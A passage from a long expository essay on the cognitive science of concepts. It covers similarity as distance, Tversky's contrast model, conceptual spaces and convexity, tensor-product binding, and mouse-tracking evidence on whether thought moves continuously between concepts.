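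Shepard derived the law from the problem a learner faces. Suppose someone eats a mushroom of a certain size and falls ill. They assume that the harmful sizes form an unbroken interval, but they don't know where it starts or how long it is. Of all the intervals of length s that contain the first mushroom's size, a fraction 1 − d/s also contain a size that differs by d, as long as d is less than s. If the interval is 10 millimetres long and the sizes differ by 2, the fraction is 80%. Averaging over the possible lengths, with a density p(s), gives

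g(d) = ∫ p(s) (1 − d/s) ds, with s running from d to infinity.

The second derivative of this function is p(d)/d, which is never negative, so the curve never gets steeper as distance grows, whatever lengths the learner thinks likely. For the density p(s) = k²s e^(−ks), the function is exactly e^(−kd), and Shepard showed that other reasonable densities give similar curves.

He tested the law against twelve data sets from people and pigeons, including data on colours, shapes, speech sounds and Morse code. For each, he used scaling to find the distances and then plotted generalisation against them. The scaling used only the rank order of the data, so it did not assume the exponential shape. Later work extended the law from single comparisons to categories. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up names for novel objects, and the chance that two objects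 got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

The derivation assumes a continuous space, but the law's success does not establish one, because a system of discrete features can produce much the same curve. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes a network that represents each stimulus by its features and by every pair of those features, and shows that the network produces an approximately exponential curve. The curve has this shape because each additional mismatch between two stimuli removes fewer shared features and pairs than the one before. If each stimulus has four features, two identical stimuli share four features and six pairs, which makes 10 elements. Stimuli that match on three features share 6 elements, and those that match on two, one or none share 3, 1 or 0.

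### The axiom that requires points in between

In 1968, Richard Beals, David Krantz and Amos Tversky worked out what similarity judgements must be like if distances are to be more than a convenient summary of them. Their axioms concern only the order of the judgements. In simplified form, the ones that matter here are:

1. People can rank all pairs of items by dissimilarity, without contradictions.
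2. Every item is equally similar to itself, and more similar to itself than to any other. It makes no difference which item of a pair comes first.
3. For any items a and c, and any smaller dissimilarity that some other pair has, there is an item b between a and c at exactly that dissimilarity from a.
4. A finite number of small steps can cover any dissimilarity, however large.

An item b is between a and c if a and c are as dissimilar as they could be, given how dissimilar each is to b. According to Tingley, data of the kind Beals, Krantz and Tversky described can be mapped into a convex space, where any two points have another between them. Distances in any two such maps differ only by a constant factor, so people only have to judge which pairs are more dissimilar to determine the ratios of distances.

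The third axiom matters most, since items in between allow a long distance to be measured in short ones. But it doesn't guarantee continuity. The seven days of the week satisfy it, because Tuesday lies between Monday and Thursday, one day from Monday, and the other cases work in the same way. A continuum also requires that there be no smallest dissimilarity between different items, and that no limit points be missing, as they were from the clock that showed only fractions.

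Finite data cannot confirm these further assumptions, because every finite table has a smallest dissimilarity. They can't fully confirm the third axiom either, since a new pair of items may introduce a dissimilarity for which no suitable item lies in between. Researchers can add ever finer shades of a colour, but eventually people cannot tell neighbouring shades apart, which violates the second axiom and raises the problem of Poincaré's weights.

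Other requirements of spatial models are easier to test. Barnes-Gutteridge (1975) tested whether the attributes of sounds contribute independently to their similarity, and concluded that it was appropriate to represent the sounds by dimensions. This approach is less promising for countries, faces and personalities, as Tversky came to argue.

### Tversky's case against distance

Tversky first attacked the requirement of symmetry. He asked 69 Israeli students whether they would rather say that North Korea is similar to China or that China is similar to North Korea, and 66 chose the first. Two groups of 77 students also rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order reversed for one group. They gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, which suggests that the preference was not only a habit of speech.

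The effect also appears when people compare letters. In an experiment by Tversky and Yoav Cohen, 32 people saw two block letters flash one after the other on a noisy screen and judged whether they were identical. One of the letters was a known standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, but only 12.4% of the time when the standard was the simpler letter.

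Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are near each other, and in the 1970s Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common. Tversky admitted that such cases don't strictly refute the inequality, since adding a large enough constant to every distance can always restore it.

His experiments on context are harder to represent in a space. He asked one group of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden, 36% Hungary and 15% Poland. For another group he replaced Poland with Norway, and 14% chose Sweden, 60% Hungary and 26% Norway. Changing the third country reversed whether Sweden or Hungary was chosen more often. Tversky proposed that people group the countries first, so when Norway is on the list, they group Sweden with Norway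 as Nordic countries and Austria with Hungary. The shift was unusually large in this case, and the average across all 20 sets of countries was 9 percentage points.

Judgements of similarity and difference can also be inconsistent with each other. When one group was asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. If both groups were judging by a single distance, the two percentages should add up to about 100.

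In place of distances, Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is, then

S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A without B) − β f(B without A).

He called this the contrast model. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β and the features that only a has count for more than those that only b has. For example, if E is four lines, F is three of them, and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, then the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. People also give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity, and to distinctive features when they judge difference. Students knew more shared and more distinctive features of the two Germanys than of Ceylon and Nepal, so they could judge the Germanys to be both more similar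 and more different.

The model also predicts ordinary ratings well. Tversky asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others to rate how similar the vehicles were. A measure computed from the lists alone had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

However, features need not be discrete. Tversky pointed out that a series of tones of increasing loudness corresponds to a series of sets of features, each containing the one before. If loudness can vary continuously, so can the size of the set. His results count against treating similarity as a fixed distance, but they don't show that concepts are built from separate parts.

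### What it costs to keep the map

Carol Krumhansl replied in 1978 that the points could stay where they were if judgements depended on more than the distance between them. She proposed that people also respond to how crowded the space is around each item:

d′(a, b) = d(a, b) + α h(a) + β h(b),

where h is the density of items nearby. Suppose China and North Korea are 4 apart, China's surroundings have density 3 and North Korea's have density 1, and α = 1 and β = 0.5. The dissimilarity of North Korea to China is then 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5, while that of China to North Korea is 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5. The model can also explain the choices for Austria, because adding Norway crowds the area around Sweden and adding Poland crowds the area around Hungary.

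But the density correction cannot make the triangle inequality fail. The two legs of a detour include every density term in the direct route, plus two more for the middle point, so the correction can only lengthen the detour relative to the direct route. It is also unclear whether the neighbours are only the few countries on the page, in which case density changes with every question, or all the countries a person knows, in which case swapping Poland for Norway on the page should make no difference.

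Changes in attention explain the triangle better. Robert Nosofsky's models of categorisation, from the 1980s onwards, stretch the dimensions that people attend to and shrink the others. They combine this with Shepard's law. According to Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann's *Generalization and similarity in exemplar models of categorization*, this approach has become common.

Suppose Jamaica is at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 6) and Russia at (8, 7), where the first number stands for geography and the second for politics, and the distance between two countries is the weighted sum of their differences. With equal weights of 0.5, the distance is 3.5 from Jamaica to Cuba, 4 from Cuba to Russia and 7.5 from Jamaica to Russia, so the triangle inequality holds. But someone comparing Jamaica with Cuba may give geography a weight of 0.9 and politics 0.1, which makes the distance 1.5. If they reverse the weights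 for Cuba and Russia, that distance is 1.6. These two distances add up to 3.1, so the triangle inequality fails if Jamaica and Russia are still compared with equal weights, at a distance of 7.5.

Nosofsky also argued, in 1991, that many asymmetries come from the individual items rather than from the relation between them. A prominent item may attract responses whatever people compare it with, so a symmetric similarity plus a bias for each item would be enough. The contrast model has the same structure, at least if the prominence of separate features simply adds up. In that case

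S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)),

which depends only on the overall prominence of each item. Asymmetry by itself therefore gives no reason to prefer features to points.

These replies preserve the map but make it less informative. Placing ten countries in two dimensions requires 20 coordinates, a bias for each country adds 10 more parameters, and attention weights add still more. A model with this many parameters can fit data that a simple map could not, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the map. More importantly, if attention changes the distances from one comparison to the next, there is no single distance between Cuba and Russia. A theory of thinking as movement would then have to specify which weights apply in order to determine how far a thought had moved.

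Computer scientists have found the same problem with vectors that represent concepts. *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* keeps the vectors but compares them with a function related to Tversky's features instead of an ordinary distance. Concepts remain points in a space, but the distances between them no longer measure how similar they are.

Similarity judgements can be hard to represent as distances even if attention stays fixed. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Itamar Gati (1982) examined attributes that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and shape. They concluded that similarity judgements for such attributes cannot satisfy both the triangle inequality and the requirement that distances add up along a line. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) replied in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*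 by keeping the triangle inequality and dropping the other requirement. They used Shepard's law to build a distance with an upper limit, so if two things are already very dissimilar, further differences add little to the distance between them.

In the simplest version, items at a distance d on the original map have a new distance of

D = √(2 − 2e^(−d)).

Items 1 apart on the map are now 1.12 apart, and items 2 apart are only 1.32 apart, so the path through the midpoint is about 70% longer than the direct distance between the ends. The midpoint still exists, but it no longer lies between the ends in the sense that Beals, Krantz and Tversky required.

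The new distance also causes a problem with smoothness. A step of 0.01 on the map has a new length of about 0.14, 14 times as long, and a step of 0.0001 becomes about 141 times as long. The ratio grows without limit as the steps shrink, so a point moving steadily along a line on the map traces a path that is continuous but has no velocity anywhere. If similarity fell as e^(−d²) instead, the ratio would approach √2 and the path would have a velocity. This is because the original curve has a sharp peak at zero distance, while e^(−d²) has a rounded one. The data are hardest to interpret near zero distance, because people confuse nearly identical things whatever the shape of the underlying curve.

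## Concepts as regions, and how they combine into thoughts

A map made from similarity judgements gives each item one point, which suits a single shade of red or a particular wolf. But the concepts of red and wolf each cover many different things, so a theory that places concepts in the space has to give them some extent. The best-known theory of this kind, which the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors began developing around 1990, treats concepts as regions. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) summarises it.

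The space has quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch, along which people find things similar or different. Each dimension has its own geometry. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero. Pitch runs from low to high, but tones an octave apart are also close in another sense, because they share many harmonics and so sound alike. Dimensions that people can't easily perceive separately, such as the hue and brightness of a colour, form a domain. Most everyday concepts draw on several domains. The concept of an apple, for example, covers a range of colours, shapes and tastes.

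People acquire some dimensions late. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and begin to tell them apart only at about age five. Gärdenfors counts this as adding a dimension to the child's space, and sees Newton's distinction between weight and mass as the same kind of change.

Gärdenfors proposes that a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. If two shades are red, every shade between them must be red too. This excludes artificial concepts such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things before some future date and to blue things after it. A green thing before the date and a blue thing well after it are both grue, but the point halfway between them is turquoise, which isn't grue on any date. Gärdenfors regards convexity as necessary for a natural concept, but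 perhaps not sufficient.

### Cups, bowls and the line between them

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. They judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. If a concept is a region, its best examples, or prototypes, can sit near the centre. One can also start from the prototypes and assign every other point to the nearest one, which divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells.

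Suppose the prototypical cup is 8 centimetres wide and 10 tall, and the prototypical bowl is 16 wide and 6 tall. An object 11 wide and 9 tall is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 from the cup and √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 from the bowl, so it counts as a cup. For an object of width w and height h, the two distances are equal when

(w − 8)² + (h − 10)² = (w − 16)² + (h − 6)².

The squares of w and h cancel, leaving the straight line 2w − h = 16. The cups are on the side where 2w − h is less than 16. Any weighted average of two objects on that side is also on that side, so the region of cups is convex. With more prototypes, each cell is the overlap of several such half-planes, and overlaps of convex regions are always convex.

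Convexity requires a rule about which things lie between which others, but it doesn't require a continuum. Gärdenfors accepts that some dimensions are discrete, such as kinship and the classification of species. The distance between two species can be the length of the path between them on the evolutionary tree. Among the seven days of the week, the weekend is convex because no day lies between Saturday and Sunday.

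### Which object is halfway?

The boundary between cups and bowls was straight because the calculation used straight-line distance. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, points out that other distances can produce regions that aren't convex. For example, if distance is the difference in width plus the difference in height, an object 13 wide and 10 tall is 5 from the cup and 7 from the bowl, and an object 9 wide and 2 tall is 9 from the cup and 11 from the bowl. Both are cups, but the object halfway between them, 11 wide and 6 tall, is a bowl, because it is 7 from the cup and 5 from the bowl.

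Gärdenfors can reply that straight-line distance is the right one for dimensions that people perceive together, but Hernández Conde considers the argument for this weak. Even with straight-line distance, regions can fail to be convex if distances from some prototypes are weighted more than distances from others. For example, if distances from the bowl prototype count double, the bowls fill a disc around it and the cups surround that disc, so the cup region isn't convex.

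Changes in attention do less damage, because stretching the whole space along one dimension keeps straight lines straight, and so keeps convex regions convex. But the boundary between cells can still move. For example, an object 12.5 wide and 10 tall is a cup under the original rule, but someone who attends only to width would call it a bowl, because it is wider than 12, the midpoint between the two widths.

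A smooth change of description can do something worse. Consider all rectangles whose width and height add up to at least 8. Plotted by width and height, they form a convex region with a straight edge. A rectangle 2 wide and 6 tall belongs to it, as does one 6 wide and 2 tall, and so does the 4-by-4 square halfway between them. Now plot the same rectangles by width and area:

(w, h) → (w, wh).

This map is smooth, and so is its inverse, since the height is the area divided by the width. The two oblong rectangles are now at (2, 12) and (6, 12). The point halfway between them is (4, 12), which represents a rectangle 4 wide and 3 tall. Its width and height add up to only 7, so it isn't in the region. The region contains the same rectangles as before, but it is no longer convex.

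On a single dimension, a continuous one-to-one change of scale either keeps the order of the points or reverses it, so the same points stay between the same others. With two or more dimensions, smoothness alone does not determine which points lie between which. Gärdenfors therefore needs more structure than Zhou and colleagues assume when they call concept space smooth. For the same reason, a homeomorphism between human concepts and a model's vectors would not guarantee that convex concepts map to convex regions, but a scaled isometry between two flat spaces would.

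If theorists can choose the dimensions freely, they can make almost any concept convex, including grue. The claim that concepts are convex regions therefore has content only if evidence fixes the dimensions beforehand, and Gärdenfors concedes that researchers have done this almost exclusively for perception. Nobody knows which dimensions define justice, for example, so we can't yet test whether it is a convex region.

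### What colour names show

The theory is easiest to test with colour. Researchers can use CIELAB, a three-dimensional space designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences. They can also use the World Color Survey, in which about 25 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips.

The linguist Gerhard Jäger tested the theory on these data and concluded that colour terms pick out convex sets in CIELAB in all the languages (*Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, Jäger, 2010). A talk from the same year, *The semantics of color terms* (Jäger, 2010), explains the method. Individual answers are very noisy, so Jäger first looked for patterns that recur across speakers and languages. Fifteen patterns accounted for 91.6% of the variation. He rebuilt each speaker's categories from such patterns, then found the flat boundary in CIELAB that best separated each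 pair of categories. On average, the resulting convex regions put 93.7% of the chips in the right category.

The patterns came from the naming data alone, without the chips' positions in CIELAB, so the smoothing did not directly build in convexity. But it may have removed real exceptions along with the noise.

Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal had offered a different explanation in 2007. They proposed that languages divide colours so that shades with the same name are as similar as possible and shades with different names are as dissimilar as possible. They scored a naming system by adding up the similarity of every pair of shades that share a name and the dissimilarity (1 minus similarity) of every pair that don't. Suppose shades a and b have a similarity of 0.9, b and c of 0.2, and a and c of 0.1. Giving a and b one name and c another scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6, while grouping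 b with c scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.2.

A computer searched for the best divisions of colour space into three, four, five and six categories, and the results resembled the colour systems of some real languages. However, *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) found that the same score gives mixed results for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory results for eleven, the usual number in industrialised societies.

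In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) compared convexity with a newer measure, efficiency, which weighs how accurately words convey colours against how much information the system requires. They rotated each language's boundaries around the ring of hues to produce 39 systems per language that nobody speaks. Like the real systems, these were highly convex. Only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all their rotated versions, but 93% were more efficient than all of them. Many of the 971,525 perfectly convex systems in a separate sample were highly inefficient.

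Convexity therefore describes colour terms fairly well but does little to explain why languages have the terms they have. Koshevoy and Szymanik (2025) argue in *Convexity (probably) makes languages efficient* that it plays a larger role, because the most convex colour systems best balance simplicity and informativeness. Imel and Zaslavsky reply that the sampling behind this result left out convex systems that are far from optimal.

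Convexity faces clearer problems outside colour. In Northern Paiute, a Native American language, grandparents and grandchildren call each other by the same term, although parents and children come between them on the family tree. Gärdenfors could reply that the relevant dimension is the number of generations between two relatives, regardless of direction. Grandparents and grandchildren would then be at the same distance and the term would be convex, but only because the dimension was chosen to fit the word.

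### Pet fish, "not" and "every"

Besides sorting things into categories, people have thoughts such as "the cup is not red" and "every guest brought a bottle." It isn't obvious how regions could combine to form these thoughts.

"Pet fish" is the standard example of the problem. As Shea explains, a typical pet is something like a dog and a typical fish something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is more like a goldfish. The midpoint between a dog and a trout doesn't represent a typical pet fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that a simple rule for combining degrees of membership also fails. The rule scores a thing's membership in a combination by its membership in the part it fits worst. If a goldfish scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.5 as a pet fish, but most people would put it near 1.

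Regions account for combined concepts such as "pet fish" better than prototypes do. The animals that are both pets and fish are those in both regions, and Shea considers it plausible that what the phrase refers to depends only on its parts and how they combine. But what counts as a typical pet fish also depends on what people know about aquariums. In Gärdenfors's theory, the noun can also affect what the adjective means. Red hair and red wine have quite different colours, and he explains this by fitting the region for red into the range of colours that hair or wine can have.

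Some combinations don't start from an existing region of the space. Shea mentions "things to sell at a garage sale", an example from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. An old lamp and a pair of skis may both qualify, but a plan unites them rather than their position on any dimension of appearance or use.

Negating a concept can produce a region that isn't convex. Orange and purple are both not red, yet red lies between them on the ring of hues. This doesn't refute Gärdenfors, because his claim is about most simple words and "not red" is a phrase. But to think that the cup is not red, someone must do more than be in or near the region for red. They must apply an operation that replaces that region with everything outside it, and that operation isn't itself a place in colour space.

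Quantifiers such as "some" and "all" can have regions of a sort, but these are ranges of numbers rather than regions in the space of cups. If k out of ten cups are chipped, "some are chipped" is true for k from 1 to 10, "most" for 6 to 10, and "all" only for 10. Each of these ranges is unbroken. "All or none" is true only for 0 and 10, which leaves a gap between them, and English has no everyday single word for it.

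This still leaves out how quantifiers combine. "A key opens every door" can mean that one master key opens them all, or that each door has some key that fits. Both readings use the same concepts and the same regions for "a" and "every", but they differ in which quantifier applies first. A theory of thought has to represent that order.

### Why the parts must be reusable

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this need for structure to argue that thought is made of symbols. They observed that someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and called this systematicity. Someone who has memorised a phrasebook, by contrast, might know one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that both thoughts contain the same three symbols in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can also build the other.

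Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed the argument at neural networks, which can learn to represent one of the thoughts without the other. If a network does have both abilities, they said, that is because its designers have used it to implement a system of symbols. Critics replied that symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either. A program's grammar could allow "Anji loves Bryce" and forbid the reverse, so the symbolic explanation also has to assume that the mind's rules are general. That seems modest, but it weakens the claim that only the symbolic view can explain systematicity.

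Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman made a more basic argument for discreteness in *Discrete Thoughts* (2003). They held that any system that must discriminate between two or more states needs discrete representations, and that higher thought constantly makes such discriminations. For instance, the mercury in a thermometer rises continuously, but a heating system that has to treat 19 degrees differently from 21 needs something that is either on or off.

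A defender of continuity can point to a ball rolling on a landscape with two valleys. Its position varies continuously, but it always comes to rest in one of the valleys, and a machine could use them as "on" and "off". Dietrich and Markman can accept this example and call the valleys discrete representations. Their argument then supports the view that the states guiding behaviour are discrete, whatever the underlying physics. They also favoured pluralism, the view that minds use several kinds of representation, so they did not claim that everything in the mind is discrete.

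Experiments that Markman and Dedre Gentner published in 1993 give one reason for a representation to have parts with roles. People saw a picture of a woman receiving food from a man and another of a woman giving food to a squirrel. When asked what in the second picture went with the woman in the first, people often chose the other woman. More people chose the squirrel, which also receives food, if they had first rated how similar the pictures were. Comparing the scenes evidently led people to match parts by role, but a single distance between two points doesn't show which parts correspond.

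### Experiments on objects and on logic

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum collected evidence of this kind in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They described a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together:

- discrete constituents
- roles that stay the same when different things fill them
- a structure of predicates and arguments, as in "the dog is brown"
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
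- availability for many kinds of inference
- abstract content

Some of their evidence comes from vision. In a method that Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs introduced in 1992, letters appear briefly in separate boxes, the empty boxes move, and a letter then reappears in one of them. People name the letter faster if it reappears in its original box. The visual system seems to keep a file for each object as it moves. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found in 2000 that the benefit can persist when a word is replaced by a picture, such as "fish" by a drawing of a fish, so the file holds something more abstract than an image.

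Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez (2011) asked people to remember the colours and orientations of several shapes. People often forgot a shape's colour while still knowing its orientation, and the two kinds of failure were largely independent. We would expect this if a file has a separate entry for each property. The colour entry can still vary by degrees, since people could report a colour as any point on a continuous wheel.

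As evidence for logical inference, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite a study of infants by Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018). Infants of 12 and 19 months watched two objects, A and B, with identical tops disappear behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When A came into view, the infants could in principle infer that the cup held B, since it held either A or B and did not hold A. They looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object.

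Longer looking shows that the infants expected something, but they might have expected it without the concepts "or" and "not". They could have imagined one object in the cup and replaced the image when it turned out to be wrong. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) gave older children a harder test, which used two pairs of cups with a sticker hidden in one cup of each pair. After seeing that one cup was empty, three-year-olds tended to choose the other cup in that pair, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. The evidence that infants represent objects with separate properties is thus stronger than the evidence that they use logical symbols.

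### "Dog bites man" in four numbers

If concepts are vectors, any method of combining them into thoughts must preserve their order. Addition doesn't: if dog is (2, 1) and man is (3, 4), their sum is (5, 5) in both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Paul Smolensky published a solution in 1990, the tensor product. It gives the roles vectors too. Let the biter be (1, 0) and the bitten be (0, 1), so that the pair of roles does the work of the verb. To bind a concept to a role, multiply each number in the concept by each number in the role and write the products in a square, with one row for each number in the concept. Dog as biter then has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and man as bitten has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Adding the squares gives the whole thought:

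| Thought | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| man bites dog | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |

The two thoughts now differ, and a simple calculation recovers their parts. To find the biter, we multiply each row, number by number, by the vector for the biter role and add the products within that row. For "dog bites man", the top row gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for dog. Any concept with a vector can take either role, so the scheme is systematic.

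The calculation is less accurate if the roles overlap. Suppose the bitten is (0.6, 0.8) instead. "Dog bites man" then has the rows (3.8, 2.4) and (3.4, 3.2), and the same calculation returns (3.8, 3.4), which is the dog plus 0.6 times the man. This is 3 away from the dog but only 1 away from the man, so picking the nearest known concept gives the wrong biter. Reading out the biter with (1, −0.75) instead cancels the contribution of the bitten and returns exactly (2, 1). Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

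Another drawback is that nested thoughts need more numbers. Representing "Ann hopes that the dog bites the man" requires binding the four numbers for the dog and the man to another role, which makes eight, and each further level doubles the total. Tony Plate's method from the 1990s compresses the products so that every thought has the same length, but the parts are recovered with some noise.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the four numbers do not contain the dog. In a written sentence, the word "dog" is a separate thing that can have effects, whereas in the sum every part is mixed with the others. Smolensky's supporters can answer that a network can read out the dog when needed, and can even act on the whole sum without reading out any part. Whether the sum has constituents depends on whether a constituent must be a separate thing.

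### Does the continuum survive?

In *Why Concepts Are (Probably) Vectors* (2024), Steven Piantadosi and colleagues argued that vectors can represent definitions, relations and procedures as well as similarities and features, and that brains could plausibly encode such vectors. They pointed to language models and to vector symbolic architectures, which bind and combine long vectors using methods related to Smolensky's. Length helps because two random vectors of 10,000 numbers are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.01, so thousands of concepts can share the same space with little interference.

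This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubt that vectors can have structure. But the way these systems work gives little support to the idea that thoughts form a continuum. The parts they recover are noisy, so many of the systems include a clean-up step that replaces each result with the nearest vector in a stored list. The list divides the space into the same kind of cells as the cups and bowls. If a result moves steadily from dog to man, the output stays at dog until halfway and then jumps to man.

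The points between two thoughts are also hard to interpret. Halfway between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", all four numbers are 2.5, so the biter and the bitten are both (2.5, 2.5), as if an average of a dog and a man were biting itself. Nobody passes through that thought on the way from one to the other. The point halfway between "dog bites man" and "wolf bites man" makes more sense. If wolf is (2.4, 1), the man stays the same and the biter becomes (2.2, 1), which might stand for a wolfdog.

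Thought is more plausibly continuous when the content of a role changes than when the arrangement of roles changes. The thought "the car is this colour" could vary smoothly with the shade, as it would if each entry in a visual file had continuous contents. Moving from this thought to "the dog bites the man" requires a different structure. The old parts could fade out as the new ones fade in, but we would then have to explain what it means for a man to be 30% present in a thought.

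Smolensky explored this possibility in later work with Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis (2014). In their model, symbols can be partly active while a person is preparing to speak, which helps to explain some slips of the tongue. The model also includes a force that pushes these blends towards fully discrete structures, so the finished sentence is discrete.

### Reasoning about a glass and imagining it

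Nicholas Shea gives regions and symbols different roles. In *Concepts as plug & play devices* (2022), he argues that a concept connects to two kinds of structure at once. It combines with other concepts to make a thought, and it gives access to special-purpose systems, such as those for seeing, moving and finding routes. People can often use the knowledge in these systems only by running a simulation.

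One of Shea's examples is a task in which people predict when water will spill from a tilted glass. People who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass could get it right. In a typical version, a wide glass and a narrow one are equally tall and filled to the same level. The water reaches the rim at an angle θ with

tan θ = gap / radius,

where the gap is the height of the rim above the water. With a gap of 3 centimetres, a glass with a radius of 3 spills at 45 degrees, and one with a radius of 6 at about 27. Few people know the formula, but their systems for planning movements have had years of practice with glasses.

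Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, stresses that simulation also needs symbols. People can imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown because they can combine concepts they have never experienced together. The combined thought sets up the scene, and perceptual systems then fill in the snow and suggest what the crab does with its claws. Reasoning can also go beyond the assumptions built into these systems, for example by working out what would happen to water without gravity.

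If Shea is right, each side of the debate has described part of the process. An imagined glass may pass through every angle between upright and 27 degrees, but the simulation's success doesn't prove this, because a series of small steps would give nearly the same answer. The conclusion that the wide glass spills first is a different kind of state. It combines concepts of the glass, spilling and order in time, and the thinker can deny it, generalise it to all wide glasses or use it to decide which glass to carry upstairs.

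## Thinking as movement between concepts

If thinking follows a path through a space of concepts, a person moving from one concept to another should pass through states in between. James could not observe such states by introspection, so researchers have looked for traces of them in hand movements, neural firing and pauses during typing.

A state between the concepts of a candle and of candy could be the thought of an intermediate object, such as a stick of sugar with a wick. It could also be a state in which both concepts are partly active, without any thought of an intermediate object. Most of the evidence concerns partial activation, so it bears more on whether thinking changes gradually than on whether concepts have other concepts between them.

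### Candle or candy

The words "candle" and "candy" begin with the same sounds, so for a moment a listener can't tell which one is coming. Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005), in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, used this overlap to study how people settle on a word. Forty-two Cornell University students saw two pictures in the upper corners of a screen and clicked on the one a recorded voice named. The names of the two pictures sounded either similar (candle and candy) or different (candle and jacket). The voice started half a second after the pictures appeared. By then most students had begun to move the mouse up from the bottom of the screen, so they heard the word while moving.

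Students clicked on the wrong picture in 8.9% of trials when the names were similar and 2.5% when they were different. Spivey and colleagues excluded these errors. In the remaining trials, similar names lengthened the average movement from 1,360 to 1,477 milliseconds and the cursor's route from 26.7 to 30.4 centimetres. The cursor also stayed midway between the pictures for longer. It was reliably closer to the correct picture from 43% of the way through the movement when the names were different, but only from 76% when they were similar.

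Spivey and colleagues concluded that while the sound is ambiguous, both words are partly active and both pictures influence the hand's movement. As one word becomes more active than the other, its picture has more influence and the hand curves smoothly towards it.

An average curve doesn't prove this. In some trials the hand might have gone straight to the candle, and in others it might have set off for the candy and turned back. The average of the two would be a gentle curve that nobody made. To check, the researchers measured how far each movement bent towards the wrong picture and computed a bimodality coefficient, which tends to be high when the data form two groups:

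b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. The bimodality coefficient is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis. A flat distribution has a coefficient of 0.555, which is the usual cutoff. For similar names, the skewness was 0.658 and the kurtosis was 3.76, so the coefficient was 1.433/3.76, or 0.38. For different names, it was 0.37.

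This test can miss a real mixture, though. If half the movements cluster around one value and half around another, three standard deviations away, the distribution has two clear humps. Its skewness is 0 and its kurtosis 2.04, so the coefficient is 0.49, below the cutoff. A second test is more convincing. Only similar names should often send the hand to the wrong picture first, so a mixture should make the two conditions' distributions differ in shape. After the researchers put both conditions on the same scale, the shapes were almost identical.

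### A word recognised late

van der Wel, Eder and colleagues (2009), in *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks*, reproduced the curves without any partly active words. In their simulation, the listener identifies the word in a discrete step. The motor system then adds a movement towards the correct picture to the upward movement already under way.

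A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the hand takes one second to rise 16 centimetres. A sideways movement of 10 centimetres, also lasting one second, begins when the listener recognises the word. Both movements follow a formula that researchers often use for reaching,

s(u) = 10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵,

where u is the fraction of the time that has passed and s is the fraction of the distance covered. If recognition comes after 0.3 seconds, then at 0.8 seconds the hand has risen 15.1 centimetres and moved 5 centimetres sideways. If recognition comes after 0.5 seconds, the hand is at the same height but has moved only 1.6 centimetres sideways. The later recognition produces a more strongly curved route, although the listener never had the wrong word in mind.

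Spivey, Dale and colleagues replied in 2010, in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*, with evidence that late recognition can't explain. In an experiment by Anuenue Kukona and colleagues, the correct picture, such as a goat, was at the top centre of the screen, with a ghost on one side and a pickle on the other. Both movements in the simulation would then go straight up, so late recognition could change the hand's speed but not its path. The cursor still curved towards the ghost.

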